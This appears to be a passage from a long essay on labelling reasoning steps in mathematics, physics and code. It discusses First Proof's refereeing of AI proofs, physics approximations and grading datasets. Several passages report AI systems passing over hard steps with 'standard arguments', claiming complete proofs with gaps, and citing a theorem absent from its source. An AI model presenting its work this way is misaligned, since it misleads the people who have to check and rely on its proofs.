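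The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't give annotators a common standard, because whether the translation is routine depends on who has to do it, even though the existence of a derivation doesn't depend on the reader. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this difficulty by requiring the derivation itself. However, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker's acceptance of a proof does not show that the formal statement captures the intended problem. Anyone who judges a research proof without a checker has to decide which omissions a suitable expert could repair.

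### How First Proof graded 39 solutions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has published a detailed record of such decisions. It tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet made public. The pilot round in February 2026 had no formal grading, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. They therefore recruited referees for the second round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Nature called that round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

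The second batch had ten problems, in fields from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and each had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four systems for up to 24 hours: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and check their work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and entries from UCLA and Princeton. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of server errors, which left 39 solutions. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard in early June, and two or three read each anonymized solution. An editorial board then combined their reports into one decision on each solution.

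| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked how to distinguish the grades. The organizers told them that a solution with a mathematical error or gap needed minor revisions if the referee was so confident that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge could fix it that they would not need to review the correction. Otherwise, it needed major revisions.

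Under this test, a referee can accept a gap without writing the missing argument, but must be willing to accept that argument unseen from a competent colleague. Readers of published papers do something similar when they accept "by density" without working through the details. For olympiad proofs, *Hard2Verify* instead required annotators to carry out the omitted check themselves.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one graded essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. The count would have been three if only essentially flawless solutions had passed, and nine if solutions needing major revisions had passed too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* noted that journals commonly use the same pass mark, "accept with minor revisions", and called it a "somewhat murky threshold".

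"Minor revisions" also covered faults other than gaps. The organizers told referees to grade a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than this, however bad its writing or citations. All three referees of UCLA's solution to Problem 1 asked for minor revisions because it omitted relevant earlier work. UCLA's solution to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, but the referees inferred the meaning from the problem statement and found the mathematics correct. Anyone converting these grades into training labels would need to distinguish solutions that lack references from those with gaps in the argument.

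### "Standard arguments"

The referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine parts in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest steps. Sometimes a solution said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. UCLA's solution to Problem 9 included the explanation "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". Lines like that raise a solution's share of correct steps without advancing the proof. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was clearly written, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that relied on insufficient standard arguments and irrelevant well-known works.

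Human authors also write "standard", usually to mean that a specialist would recognize the argument from its name. A referee can rely on the word if the author has a record of using it accurately, or at least has a reputation to lose. The referees had no such reason to trust the word from an anonymous model. It was unreliable even where the mathematics was right. In ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 9, which passed, some of the results described as "standard" came from recent papers.

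Requiring more references does not solve this. OpenAI prompted ChatGPT to give either a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. On Problem 4, ChatGPT formally complied by citing a "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such statement. The deduction from the quoted theorem to the answer was trivial and valid, so an annotator who did not check the citation could have given every step a positive label.

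### One disputed step

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 depended on the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere". The problem concerns a curve with fixed ends that moves under random noise, with an additional push wherever its height is exactly zero. The task was to prove or disprove that the process has at most one invariant distribution, which is a probability distribution over shapes of the curve that stays the same as the process runs.

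The solution correctly proved that an invariant distribution μ exists, which was already known. To show that μ is the only one, it relied on absolute continuity. A distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to μ if every event with probability zero under μ also has probability zero under that distribution. The solution cited a result about the resolvent, a weighted average over time of where the process goes from a given starting shape. One referee said that this result gives absolute continuity only for almost every starting shape, and that the solution wrongly took it to cover all of them.

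A much simpler process shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a point in the interval from 0 to 1 jumps at each turn to a uniformly random position, except that a point at 0 stays there. The uniform distribution is invariant. The next position is uniformly distributed from every starting point except 0, so absolute continuity holds for almost every start. But the distribution that always puts the point at 0 is also invariant, so uniqueness fails because of a single point that has probability zero under the uniform distribution. If absolute continuity held from every start, this second distribution could not be invariant.

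The sentence that made ChatGPT's solution fail nevertheless appears to be true. ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem, which all three referees rated essentially flawless, proved absolute continuity at any later time with respect to the Gaussian distribution that is invariant without the extra push. With the push, the invariant distribution is μ, which is that Gaussian distribution reweighted by e^(2L), where L is the total length of the part of the interval on which the curve is above zero. Since L lies between 0 and 1, the weight lies between 1 and e². The Gaussian distribution and μ therefore give probability zero to the same events, so ProofCouncil's result also holds for μ.

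An annotator who labels the step by its truth would therefore mark it correct, while one who asks whether it follows from the cited result would mark it incorrect. The gap is far from minor under First Proof's test. ProofCouncil had to prove a new estimate to control the extra push, and the mathematicians who contributed the problem spent four to five weeks on their own solution. ChatGPT's own solution called absolute continuity from every starting shape the "key point". All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

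The repairs that referees described for other solutions ranged from consulting a textbook to doing new research.

| Solution | Disputed step | What a repair would take | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Problem 2 | One step is unclear | A formula found in some linear algebra textbooks | Minor revisions |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 10 | Some computations are confusing and unjustified | Two days to a week of an expert's time | Major revisions |
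| ChatGPT, Problem 10 | The main technical result rests on a citation, with no account of how to apply it | Significant further arguments, though the approach works | Major revisions |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 8 | A "fact" attributed to the literature is not there | Substantial work, and the fact is only probably true | Reject |

UCLA's minor revisions on Problem 2 were mainly for using another mathematician's work without credit, and the unclear step did not prevent a pass. The last two rows describe similar faults with different outcomes. The referees knew that ChatGPT's approach to Problem 10 could work. For Problem 8, they spent a long time looking for a proof of ProofCouncil's "fact", found only some ideas, and debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. If they had found a short proof during the meeting, the same text might well have received a better grade.

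### A partial answer that passed

Omitting cases is a serious fault in an olympiad proof, but a research problem may have cases that nobody can settle. Problem 3 takes non-negative weights that sum to 1 and keeps each one independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, for every choice of weights, the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p.

Some values of p are easy to exclude. With two weights of 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches p only if both are kept, which has probability p², less than p. With three weights of 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must be kept, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p (0.352 at p = 0.4). The property holds at 1/2 and 1, so only the values up to 1/3 remain to be settled. The mathematicians who contributed the problem could prove the property only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected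 that proving it all the way to 1/3 might be about as hard as fully resolving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

ProofCouncil proved the property for p = 1/k, where k is a whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. This leaves most of the range open, but all three referees judged the mathematics correct and new and recommended minor revisions. UCLA and ChatGPT tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3, using lemmas that were not in the sources they cited. Referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and noted that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would imply a form of an open conjecture. Both solutions were rejected. Princeton's solution was also rejected because it proved the case p = 1/k by a known method and then wrongly claimed that no other positive values work.

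The referees thus judged completeness against what mathematicians currently know. Under the *Hard2Verify* instructions, an annotator would probably mark the last step of ProofCouncil's solution incorrect because the answer omits most of the remaining values. A theorem about p = 1/k is complete if the author presents it as covering only that case, so the label on a concluding line depends on the scope of its claim.

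### Scores below zero

The organizers changed the grading for the third batch, in October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes double-blind review with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A missing citation was therefore no longer graded in the same category as a small mathematical error. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above.

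The negative scores gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they lacked a proof. In June, UCLA acknowledged the gap in its solution to Problem 5, while ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, and both were rejected. In October, declining a problem scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, a system with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 points on average by submitting, so it should submit only if q is above one half. Scores between these extremes complicate the calculation, but a wrong proof presented as complete still scores lower than no submission.

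| System | Base model or developer | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several models, mainly from OpenAI | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 |
| MerLean | OpenAI models | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems, and three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. Counting only correct solutions scores the five blanks the same as five wrong proofs, although the blanks would have taken a reader much less work. In *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark*, First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one system, setting aside exposition and citations.

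First Proof also reported that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, that implies a June total of seven, although referees had passed only six of its solutions. The seventh is presumably Problem 6, which ProofCouncil couldn't answer because of the server errors but which Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved. The problems, base models and scoring rules all changed between the two rounds, so one cannot tell from the rise whether referees became stricter or more lenient.

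Separate scores also revealed weaknesses that a single grade would hide, since a correct proof can still leave the reader with a lot of work. Only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of 10 for ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as one of its base models. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

### The reader a gap assumes

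The size of a gap in a proof depends on what its reader knows. Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution to a related conjecture could solve the problem fairly quickly. He thought someone without that knowledge might work on it for years. Problem 1's contributors took several days to find their example, but a referee remarked that an expert in two particular lines of earlier work could have solved the problem in a few hours. A proof that said only "by an adaptation of Schwartz's argument" would leave readers who didn't know that argument with a research project rather than a short exercise.

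First Proof recruited separate specialists for each problem, which is expensive and makes their verdicts hard to pool. OpenAI could describe a single reader for PRM800K, with a calculator and about half a minute per step, but no such reader exists for both stochastic equations and von Neumann algebras. A positive label from the referees of Problem 5 means that experts in stochastic equations could supply what is missing, and a model trained on the label alone would not learn which experts' knowledge the label depends on. Surveys of mathematicians have found that even specialists in the same field may disagree.

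A label is easier to interpret if it comes with the repair. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges research proofs. They say that the proof certainly has a problem, because every published proof compresses some steps, and that the model's job is to determine how serious the worst problem is. The model must grade each flaw by the repair it managed or failed to make, and it may not choose a level without doing the corresponding work. If a hypothesis seems to be missing, the model should first consider that the author probably established it elsewhere.

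The method worked moderately well in a test on proofs from withdrawn submissions to a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026. When one proof had a flaw identified by reviewers and another had been described by them as correct, the judge gave the first a higher severity score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's failure to find a repair is weak evidence that none exists, just as the First Proof referees' failure to prove the "fact" in Problem 8 did not show that it was false. But if the model writes out a repair, another reader can check it, which they cannot do with a score alone.

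Research proofs also need labels that record what each step depends on. *PACE* (2026), which tests AI agents on research proofs, adds up credit for the required parts of an argument, adjusts it for dependencies between them and subtracts points for further gaps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built a research platform that records a step's own verdict separately from faults it inherits. In their demonstration, a theorem passes its local check, which assumes that its premises hold, but carries a warning because one of its lemmas is wrong. Repairing the lemma can remove the warning without changing the local verdict.

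Such repairs are common in new mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. By October 10, it had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), who reported these figures in *On mass-produced math*, considered such corrections normal for work at the frontier. A dataset labeled on the day of release would have needed corrections within the week. For the 14 repaired proofs, a useful correction would have included both the new label and the missing or mended argument.

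## Approximation in physics

Many steps in physics replace one quantity with another that is not equal to it. A referee who finds a gap in a research proof can ask for the missing argument, but no argument would make these two quantities equal. For a swinging pendulum, physicists routinely replace sin θ with θ, although the two are equal only when the pendulum hangs straight down. They accept the step when they have reason to believe the error is small enough for the problem at hand. Solutions often leave that reason unstated, so the annotator has to work it out.

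### The pendulum

A small weight hangs from a light rod of length L and swings under gravity, g. If θ is the angle from the vertical in radians, Newton's second law gives

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. The exact solution requires special functions. Replacing sin θ with θ turns the equation into that of a simple oscillation, with period

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

For a 1-meter pendulum this is 2.006 seconds, however far it swings.

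The size of the error comes from the first term that the replacement drops. Since sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + …, the approximation overstates the pull toward the center by a fraction of about θ²/6, or 2% at 20 degrees. The period suffers less, because the pendulum spends most of each swing at smaller angles and because the period depends on the square root of the pull. Averaged over a swing with maximum angle θ₀, the pull is weaker than the approximation assumes by about θ₀²/8, and the period is longer by half that fraction:

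T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

At 20 degrees, or 0.349 radians, the correction is 0.0076, so the simple formula gives a period about 0.8% too short. At 90 degrees the correction is 0.15, but the next terms also matter at that angle. The exact period is 2.368 seconds, 18% longer than T₀.

Suppose a solution contains the line "sin θ ≈ θ, so T = 2π√(L/g)". Its label depends on the task.

| Task | Effect of the approximation | Label |
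|---|---|---|
| Find the period at 20° to within 5% | Period 0.8% too short | Correct |
| Time the swing at 20° and find g to within 1% | g comes out 1.5% too low | Incorrect |
| Find the period at 90° to within 5% | True period 18% longer | Incorrect |
| Find how the period depends on the size of the swing | The whole effect disappears | Incorrect |

The maximum angle determines the size of the error, the question determines how much error is acceptable, and the label comes from comparing the two. The line is acceptable up to about 23 degrees if the period may be off by 1%, but only up to about 7 degrees if it may be off by 0.1%. No angle is safe in the last task, because the approximation drops the term the question asks about, as replacing ln(1+x) with x did in the earlier limit problem. Textbook problems often specify "small oscillations", which permits the solver to use the formula,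 but an annotator who reads only the solution won't see that.

### Other checks on an approximation

The pendulum approximation is controlled, meaning that it has a small parameter, θ₀², and an estimate of the error in terms of that parameter. Physicists also rely on less informative checks.

A dimensional check tests whether both sides of an equation have the same units. For the period of a pendulum of length L, it rejects T = 2π√(g/L), because the only combination of L and the gravitational acceleration g with units of time is √(L/g). It can't test whether the starting angle θ₀ is small enough for the approximation, because an angle in radians has no units. The small-angle formula T = 2π√(L/g) therefore passes, as the exact formula does, even though the true period at 90 degrees is 18% longer.

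Comparing an approximation with a known case can reveal an error, but only if the approximation fails in that case. Gravity at height h above a planet of radius R is g/(1 + h/R)², where g is its value at the surface, and a common approximation is g(1 − 2h/R). The two agree at h = 0, so a check at the surface alone would find no error. At 400 kilometers above the Earth, roughly the height of the International Space Station, they agree to about 1%. At h = R the true value is g/4, but the approximation gives −g, which would mean that gravity pushes objects away from the planet.

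Agreement with experiment can support a step that has no error estimate, but it usually tests the result of a whole calculation. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom gives the correct energy levels, −13.6/n² electronvolts, by assuming that the electron's angular momentum is n times h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. In modern quantum mechanics, the electron has zero orbital angular momentum in the lowest level. A solution based on Bohr's assumption therefore reaches the measured energies through a false step, and a grader could reasonably accept it in a school exam but reject it in a quantum mechanics course.

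### The replica method

Physicists keep using some approximations whose errors they can't bound, because the results have repeatedly turned out to be right. One well-known example is the replica method for systems with built-in randomness. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied it to a model of a spin glass, a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. The model has N spins, each equal to +1 or −1, and a random coupling between every pair.

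The energy and entropy follow from a quantity Z, which adds up a weight for each of the 2^N arrangements of the spins. Physicists need the average of ln Z over the random couplings. Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so they take a detour:

1. Write ln Z as the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches 0. This is true for any positive Z.
2. For a whole number n, treat Zⁿ as the sum for n copies of the system, called replicas, that share the same couplings. The average of Zⁿ is then easy to calculate exactly.
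3. For very large N, find the set of overlaps that dominates this average. An overlap measures how similar two replicas are.
4. Guess the pattern of the overlaps. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that all pairs of replicas are equally similar.
5. Take the formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, apply it to fractional n, and let n approach 0.

Step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps. Since sin(πn) is zero at every whole number, adding it to the formula would leave every value derived in steps 2 to 4 unchanged, but it would change the slope at n = 0, which is the answer, by π. The method also makes N large before n approaches 0, although the original problem requires the opposite order.

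Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's result gave an entropy of about −0.16 per spin at absolute zero, in units of Boltzmann's constant, but the entropy of a system with separate, countable arrangements can't be negative. The fault was in step 4. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi proposed a pattern in which replicas form groups within groups, with different degrees of similarity. This removed the negative entropy and changed the lowest energy per spin from −0.798 to about −0.763 in the model's units.

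In 2003 Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's formula is a bound on the true free energy, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand published a proof that it is exact as N goes to infinity. Both proofs compared the spin glass with simpler systems by gradually changing one into the other, and neither used step 5. An annotator who labels lines by whether they are true can now accept Parisi's final formula, but one who labels them by whether they follow from the previous line should still reject step 5.

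The two guesses in step 4 initially had much the same justification. A physical check ruled out one, and a proof confirmed the other, Parisi's, 27 years after he made it. In 1980, a dataset with only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" would have had no suitable label for Parisi's guess.

### Whether physicists need proofs

Mathematicians and physicists argued over such results in the 1990s, when physicists working on string theory and quantum fields were making new claims about geometry and knots. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in physics, by correcting speculation and making results reliable enough for others to use. In their view, physicists who made mathematical claims without either check were leaving mathematicians to work out which ones were true.

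Jaffe and Quinn worried mainly about the harm that unproved claims do to other researchers. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues had been working on the same problem. They returned to it two years later, when no proof had appeared, and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. Jaffe and Quinn also thought that unproved claims discourage others from doing the work, since whoever proves a result that a famous person has already announced gets little credit. They wanted authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof".

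In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, the mathematician Michael Atiyah accepted the distinction but thought that enforcing it this way would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He pointed out that mathematicians had already proved many of the physicists' formulas by other methods, which gave him more confidence in the physicists' arguments. The later proof of Parisi's formula fits this pattern. But neither these successes nor Jaffe and Quinn's examples of failures are enough to estimate how reliable a method is, because that would require counting all the claims made with it, including the ones that researchers quietly dropped.

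Benoit Mandelbrot, who pioneered fractal geometry, objected in his reply that proof often arrives too late to help. His example was percolation, the study of how connected paths form in a random medium. Physicists had discovered a long list of its properties while mathematicians lagged far behind. This is a good reason for physicists not to wait for proof, but it doesn't show that a result they have tested in a few cases is safe to use elsewhere. Jaffe and Quinn recall that Richard Feynman was content to test mathematical statements on a few well-chosen cases. The choice of cases matters as much as the agreement, because someone who tested the pendulum formula only at 5 and 10 degrees would find errors of 0.05% and 0.2% and might wrongly conclude that it always works.

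Saunders Mac Lane, a mathematician, objected to comparing proof with experiment. Mac Lane wrote that experiments depend on instruments and may not be final, whereas a proof that there are infinitely many primes stays valid. Glimm, one of Jaffe's coauthors on the phase-transition proofs, observed that a scientific conclusion needs true hypotheses as well as valid reasoning, and that experiments, unlike proofs, also test the hypotheses. For instance, a theorem can establish the period of an ideal pendulum, but only a measurement can show whether air resistance matters for a real one. Glimm therefore wanted work that spans mathematics and physics to meet the standards of both.

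Rigorous results can also be hard to apply. The Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out certain kinds of order, such as ordinary magnetism, in many models of thin layers at any temperature above absolute zero. *Mathematical Rigor in Physics* (2022) notes that numerical results from the same models often appear to violate it. One possible reason is that the theorem concerns infinitely large systems, while a simulated system is finite and can look ordered throughout. For such a finite system, it would be a mistake to mark the step "this sample is magnetized" as incorrect because of the theorem.

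In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn explained that their article was for mathematicians and for physicists who wanted their work to count as mathematics. They said a different style might be entirely appropriate for "physicists doing physics". By this rule, Parisi could use the replica method freely in a physics paper but would need to label the result as a prediction in a mathematics journal. That seems a modest requirement, as long as the label doesn't hide how strong the evidence is.

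In 1987 the mathematical physicist Albert Schwarz guessed that a certain quantum field theory would produce the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps to tell knots apart. A year later Edward Witten gave a detailed argument for this, without a full proof, and his argument led to hundreds of papers. Under Jaffe and Quinn's scheme, both the guess and the argument would be conjectures. Schwarz proposed a series of labels from A to F instead. An A paper contains a complete proof. A C paper is written for physicists, but adding conditions to make it rigorous would be easy. An E paper has gaps that the author believes others can fill without essentially new ideas, and the argument in an F paper can't be made rigorous by the same methods.

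This scale can also be used to grade individual steps. Replacing sin θ with θ would get a C, because anyone can add a limit on the angle and a bound on the error. Step 5 of the replica method was closer to an F. An annotator using binary labels would reject both steps if the standard is proof, and accept both if the standard is what physicists customarily do.

### Using an inconsistent object safely

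The philosopher Kevin Davey defends physicists on different grounds. In *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?* (2001), he argues that they may use concepts without a rigorous definition if they restrict the arguments in which those concepts appear, which keeps them away from calculations that would lead to contradictions.

The Dirac delta function, δ(x), illustrates how this works. It is supposed to be zero everywhere except at x = 0 and yet have a total area of 1. No ordinary function has both properties, since a function that differs from zero at a single point has area 0. John von Neumann complained about its "self-contradictory properties", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory and Mathematical Rigor* recounts. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, describes how Paul Dirac avoided trouble by using δ only as a factor inside an integral.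 There it has one clear effect, which is to pick out the value of another function at zero:

∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0)

The restriction matters when someone squares δ. One can approximate δ by narrower and narrower spikes of area 1, each dented in the middle so that its height at x = 0 is c. Replacing one factor in ∫ δ(x)δ(x) dx with these spikes gives c. Since c could be any number, the integral has no definite value. An annotator following Dirac's practice would accept the first use of δ and reject the second, without needing a definition of δ. Laurent Schwartz supplied a rigorous theory in the 1940s, in which the first equation effectively becomes the definition.

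Davey's account explains why physicists can reason reliably with a faulty concept, but it requires someone to know the restrictions. Textbooks on particle scattering do square a delta function. They treat the process as lasting a long but finite time, interpret the extra factor as that time, and divide by it to get a rate. The result is correct, so the labeling rule "never square δ" is too strict. McCullough-Benner finds that the engineer Oliver Heaviside often set such restrictions case by case, using the physical meaning of a calculation to decide which mathematical steps to allow. Davey argues that the way mathematics applies to the physical world can sometimes justify the restrictions. Even so, an annotator who knows the mathematics but not the physical situation couldn't reconstruct all of them.

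### How physics datasets define an error

Several datasets now evaluate intermediate steps in physics. PhysReason, for example, scores both final answers and solution steps, according to *PhysAlign* (2026). The datasets' definitions of an error vary, and few address the range in which a formula holds.

*Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It trains small language models on school and early undergraduate physics, and sorts errors into misreading the problem, misapplying a concept and miscalculating. Conceptual errors include a "principle applied outside validity conditions", so using T₀ at 90 degrees is a conceptual error, but using it at 20 degrees may be fine.

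The prompt for the verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o, doesn't include the full definition. It describes a conceptual error only as the wrong "physics law, formula, or principle applied" and doesn't mention validity conditions, approximations or an acceptable size of error. The pendulum formula is not wrong in itself, so a verifier could follow the prompt and accept the formula at any angle. The verifier also receives a reference solution, which might help it catch the error if the solution treats large angles correctly.

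The verifier's verdict on an approximation has a large effect on training. The reward is the number of the first wrong step divided by one more than the total number of steps. If a seven-step solution uses sin θ ≈ θ in step 2 and the verifier counts this as an error, the reward is 2/8, or 0.25. If the verifier accepts it and finds no other errors, the reward is 1. Jaiswal and colleagues justify stopping at the first error by arguing that any error invalidates every later inference. That is reasonable for a wrong law, but the error from an approximation can shrink in later steps, as the 2% error in the pendulum's pull became a 0.8% error in its period.

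The reference solutions also contain approximations. In one problem, a radioactive substance X decays into Y, which decays into Z. The solution rounds the amounts of X and Y to 1.92 × 10¹⁹ and 5.76 × 10¹⁹ nuclei, subtracts them from the initial 10²⁰, and gets 2.32 × 10¹⁹ for Z. Keeping more digits until the end gives 2.30 × 10¹⁹, so the reference is about 0.8% too high, and a model that did the arithmetic more carefully would get a different answer. GPT-4o may well overlook the difference, but its instructions don't tell it to.

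When the verifier finds a conceptual error, the system looks up the relevant physics in a formula sheet and uses it to write feedback. The sheet limits a formula for light passing through a prism to small prism angles, but it gives g(1 − 2h/R) for gravity at height h with no limit on h. A model that used this formula far above the Earth could therefore get the same formula back as its correction. The sheet also gives h/2π, where h is Planck's constant, as the minimum product of the uncertainties in position and momentum. This is a common rough estimate, but the exact minimum for standard deviations is half as large, and some quantum states reach it.

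Four people with qualifying scores in a national engineering entrance exam classified the errors in the models' solutions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. For every model, it was lowest on JEEBench, one of the two question sets that the team classed as hard. After training, more than 42% of each model's wrong answers on the main test still contained conceptual errors. That category includes both solutions that used the wrong law and solutions that used a valid law outside its range, so neither this percentage nor the kappa values measure how well the annotators agreed about approximations.

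Other classifications have no obvious place for an approximation. *PHYBench* (2025) located the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 problems and separated failures to understand the physical situation from failures of reasoning. It divided reasoning steps into symbolic ones, which rearrange existing equations, and semantic ones, which introduce equations that the earlier ones don't entail. More than 90% of the reasoning errors were semantic. By this definition, replacing sin θ with θ is a semantic step even though it looks like algebra, because the original equation doesn't entail the new one. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) defines a conceptual error as a failure to understand or apply fundamental concepts correctly, so whoever inspects the solution must decide whether using a correct formula outside its valid range counts.

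Some automated judges also lack the context they need to decide whether an approximation is acceptable. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), a DeepSeek model rates a derivation on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, which could express partial approval of an approximation. But the model is given only the solution being rated and a reference solution, not the question. Unless one of the solutions repeats the pendulum's maximum angle and the accuracy required, the judge can't determine whether T₀ is acceptable. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gives its judge the question, but checks for errors of comprehension, concept and calculation only when the final answer is wrong, so an unjustified approximation that leads to the right answer never gets a label. *Multi-Physics* (2025) has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step as correct or incorrect and reports the average share of correct steps, so a rough estimate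 and a misused law in the same solution can lower the score by the same amount.

Datasets can also lose the most informative cases when annotators disagree. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers physics along with other sciences and logic, three annotators independently looked for the first wrong step and explained the error. If they still had no majority after cross-checking, the team discarded the solution. About 15% of the data was discarded over the whole process. Solutions on which experts differ about an approximation are likely candidates for removal, so a verifier tested on the remaining data would face fewer decisions that depend on a standard of rigor. The physics part of *PRMBench* (2025) has 1,619 solutions with an average of 7.3 steps, of which 2.7 contain errors. It scores reward models on how well they judge whether each step is correct and whether it is redundant, but a step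 can be neither false nor redundant and still omit a necessary limit on when it applies.

Grading for research tasks comes closer to how physicists assess approximations. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 tasks from published studies, mostly on the interaction of light with matter. A grader applied 20 criteria to each attempt, including some on whether the agent had run suitable checks and justified the range of its conclusions. It also rated the whole investigation from 0 to 4. A 3 means the evidence supports the main conclusion but significant gaps in validation or scope remain. Many unchecked approximations that probably work fit this description.

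Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10 on the individual criteria, 83 (36.2%) failed to reach a 4 overall. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, could run its own checks, but these could not replace analysis missing from the agent's work. An agent that used the small-angle pendulum formula at 20 degrees without discussing the angle could therefore lose credit, even if the grader calculated that the error was only 0.8%. In *Hard2Verify*, by contrast, annotators filled in an omitted argument and accepted the step if the argument held.

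Five experts with training in physics reviewed 200 of the grader's individual judgments and agreed with 81.8% of those on the 20 criteria. Agreement was 75.9% on criteria that Mao and colleagues had explicitly linked to completing the investigation.

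## Programming

A program is a set of instructions, which can't be true or false, so programmers judge code against a specification, a statement of what the program must do. For example, a function that sorts numbers from largest to smallest is correct only if the user wanted that order. The specification may be a sentence in a bug report, a set of tests or a logical formula. Like the accuracy required in a physics problem, it is usually stated outside the solution, and an annotator can't label the code without seeing it.

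### Lines, functions and actions

Code divides into steps less naturally than a written proof does. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, note that earlier work often treated each line as a step, which produces hundreds of steps for some programs. They prompted models to organize programs into functions and treated each function as a step. In their example, a program that finds the median of two sorted arrays, the main function comes first and calls two helper functions that the model has not yet written. A judge assessing that first step must assume that the helpers will match their names and descriptions.

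The team tested the method on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 77.1% of them without help. Choosing among eight candidate programs raised this to 80.9% with the function-level reward model, 78.1% with a line-level one and 79.4% with a model that scored only whole programs. The gap between 80.9% and 79.4% is only two problems. The team also reorganized the code and corrected noisy training labels, so the result does not isolate the effect of step size.

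Coding agents are models that work in a repository of files and can run commands, so labeling their work requires a broader definition of a step. An agent may edit a file, run the tests, search for a function name, or write a planning sentence such as "the error probably comes from the date parser". The sentence can be true or false and the edit can meet or miss a specification, but a search command can only be more or less useful.

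### Hoare triples and the midpoint bug

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a compact way to specify a piece of code, now known as a Hoare triple:

{P} S {Q}

The triple {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before the code S runs, and S finishes, then condition Q holds afterward. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is valid, where := means "becomes", but changing the final condition to {x = 6} makes the triple invalid. The instruction is the same in both cases, so its label depends on the conditions around it.

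Binary search, which looks for a target number in a sorted array, shows how such conditions support a proof:

1. Set low to the first position in the array and high to the last.
2. While low ≤ high, set mid to the position halfway between them.
3. If the entry at mid is the target, return mid. If it is too small, set low to mid + 1. If it is too large, set high to mid − 1.
4. If low passes high, report that the target is absent.

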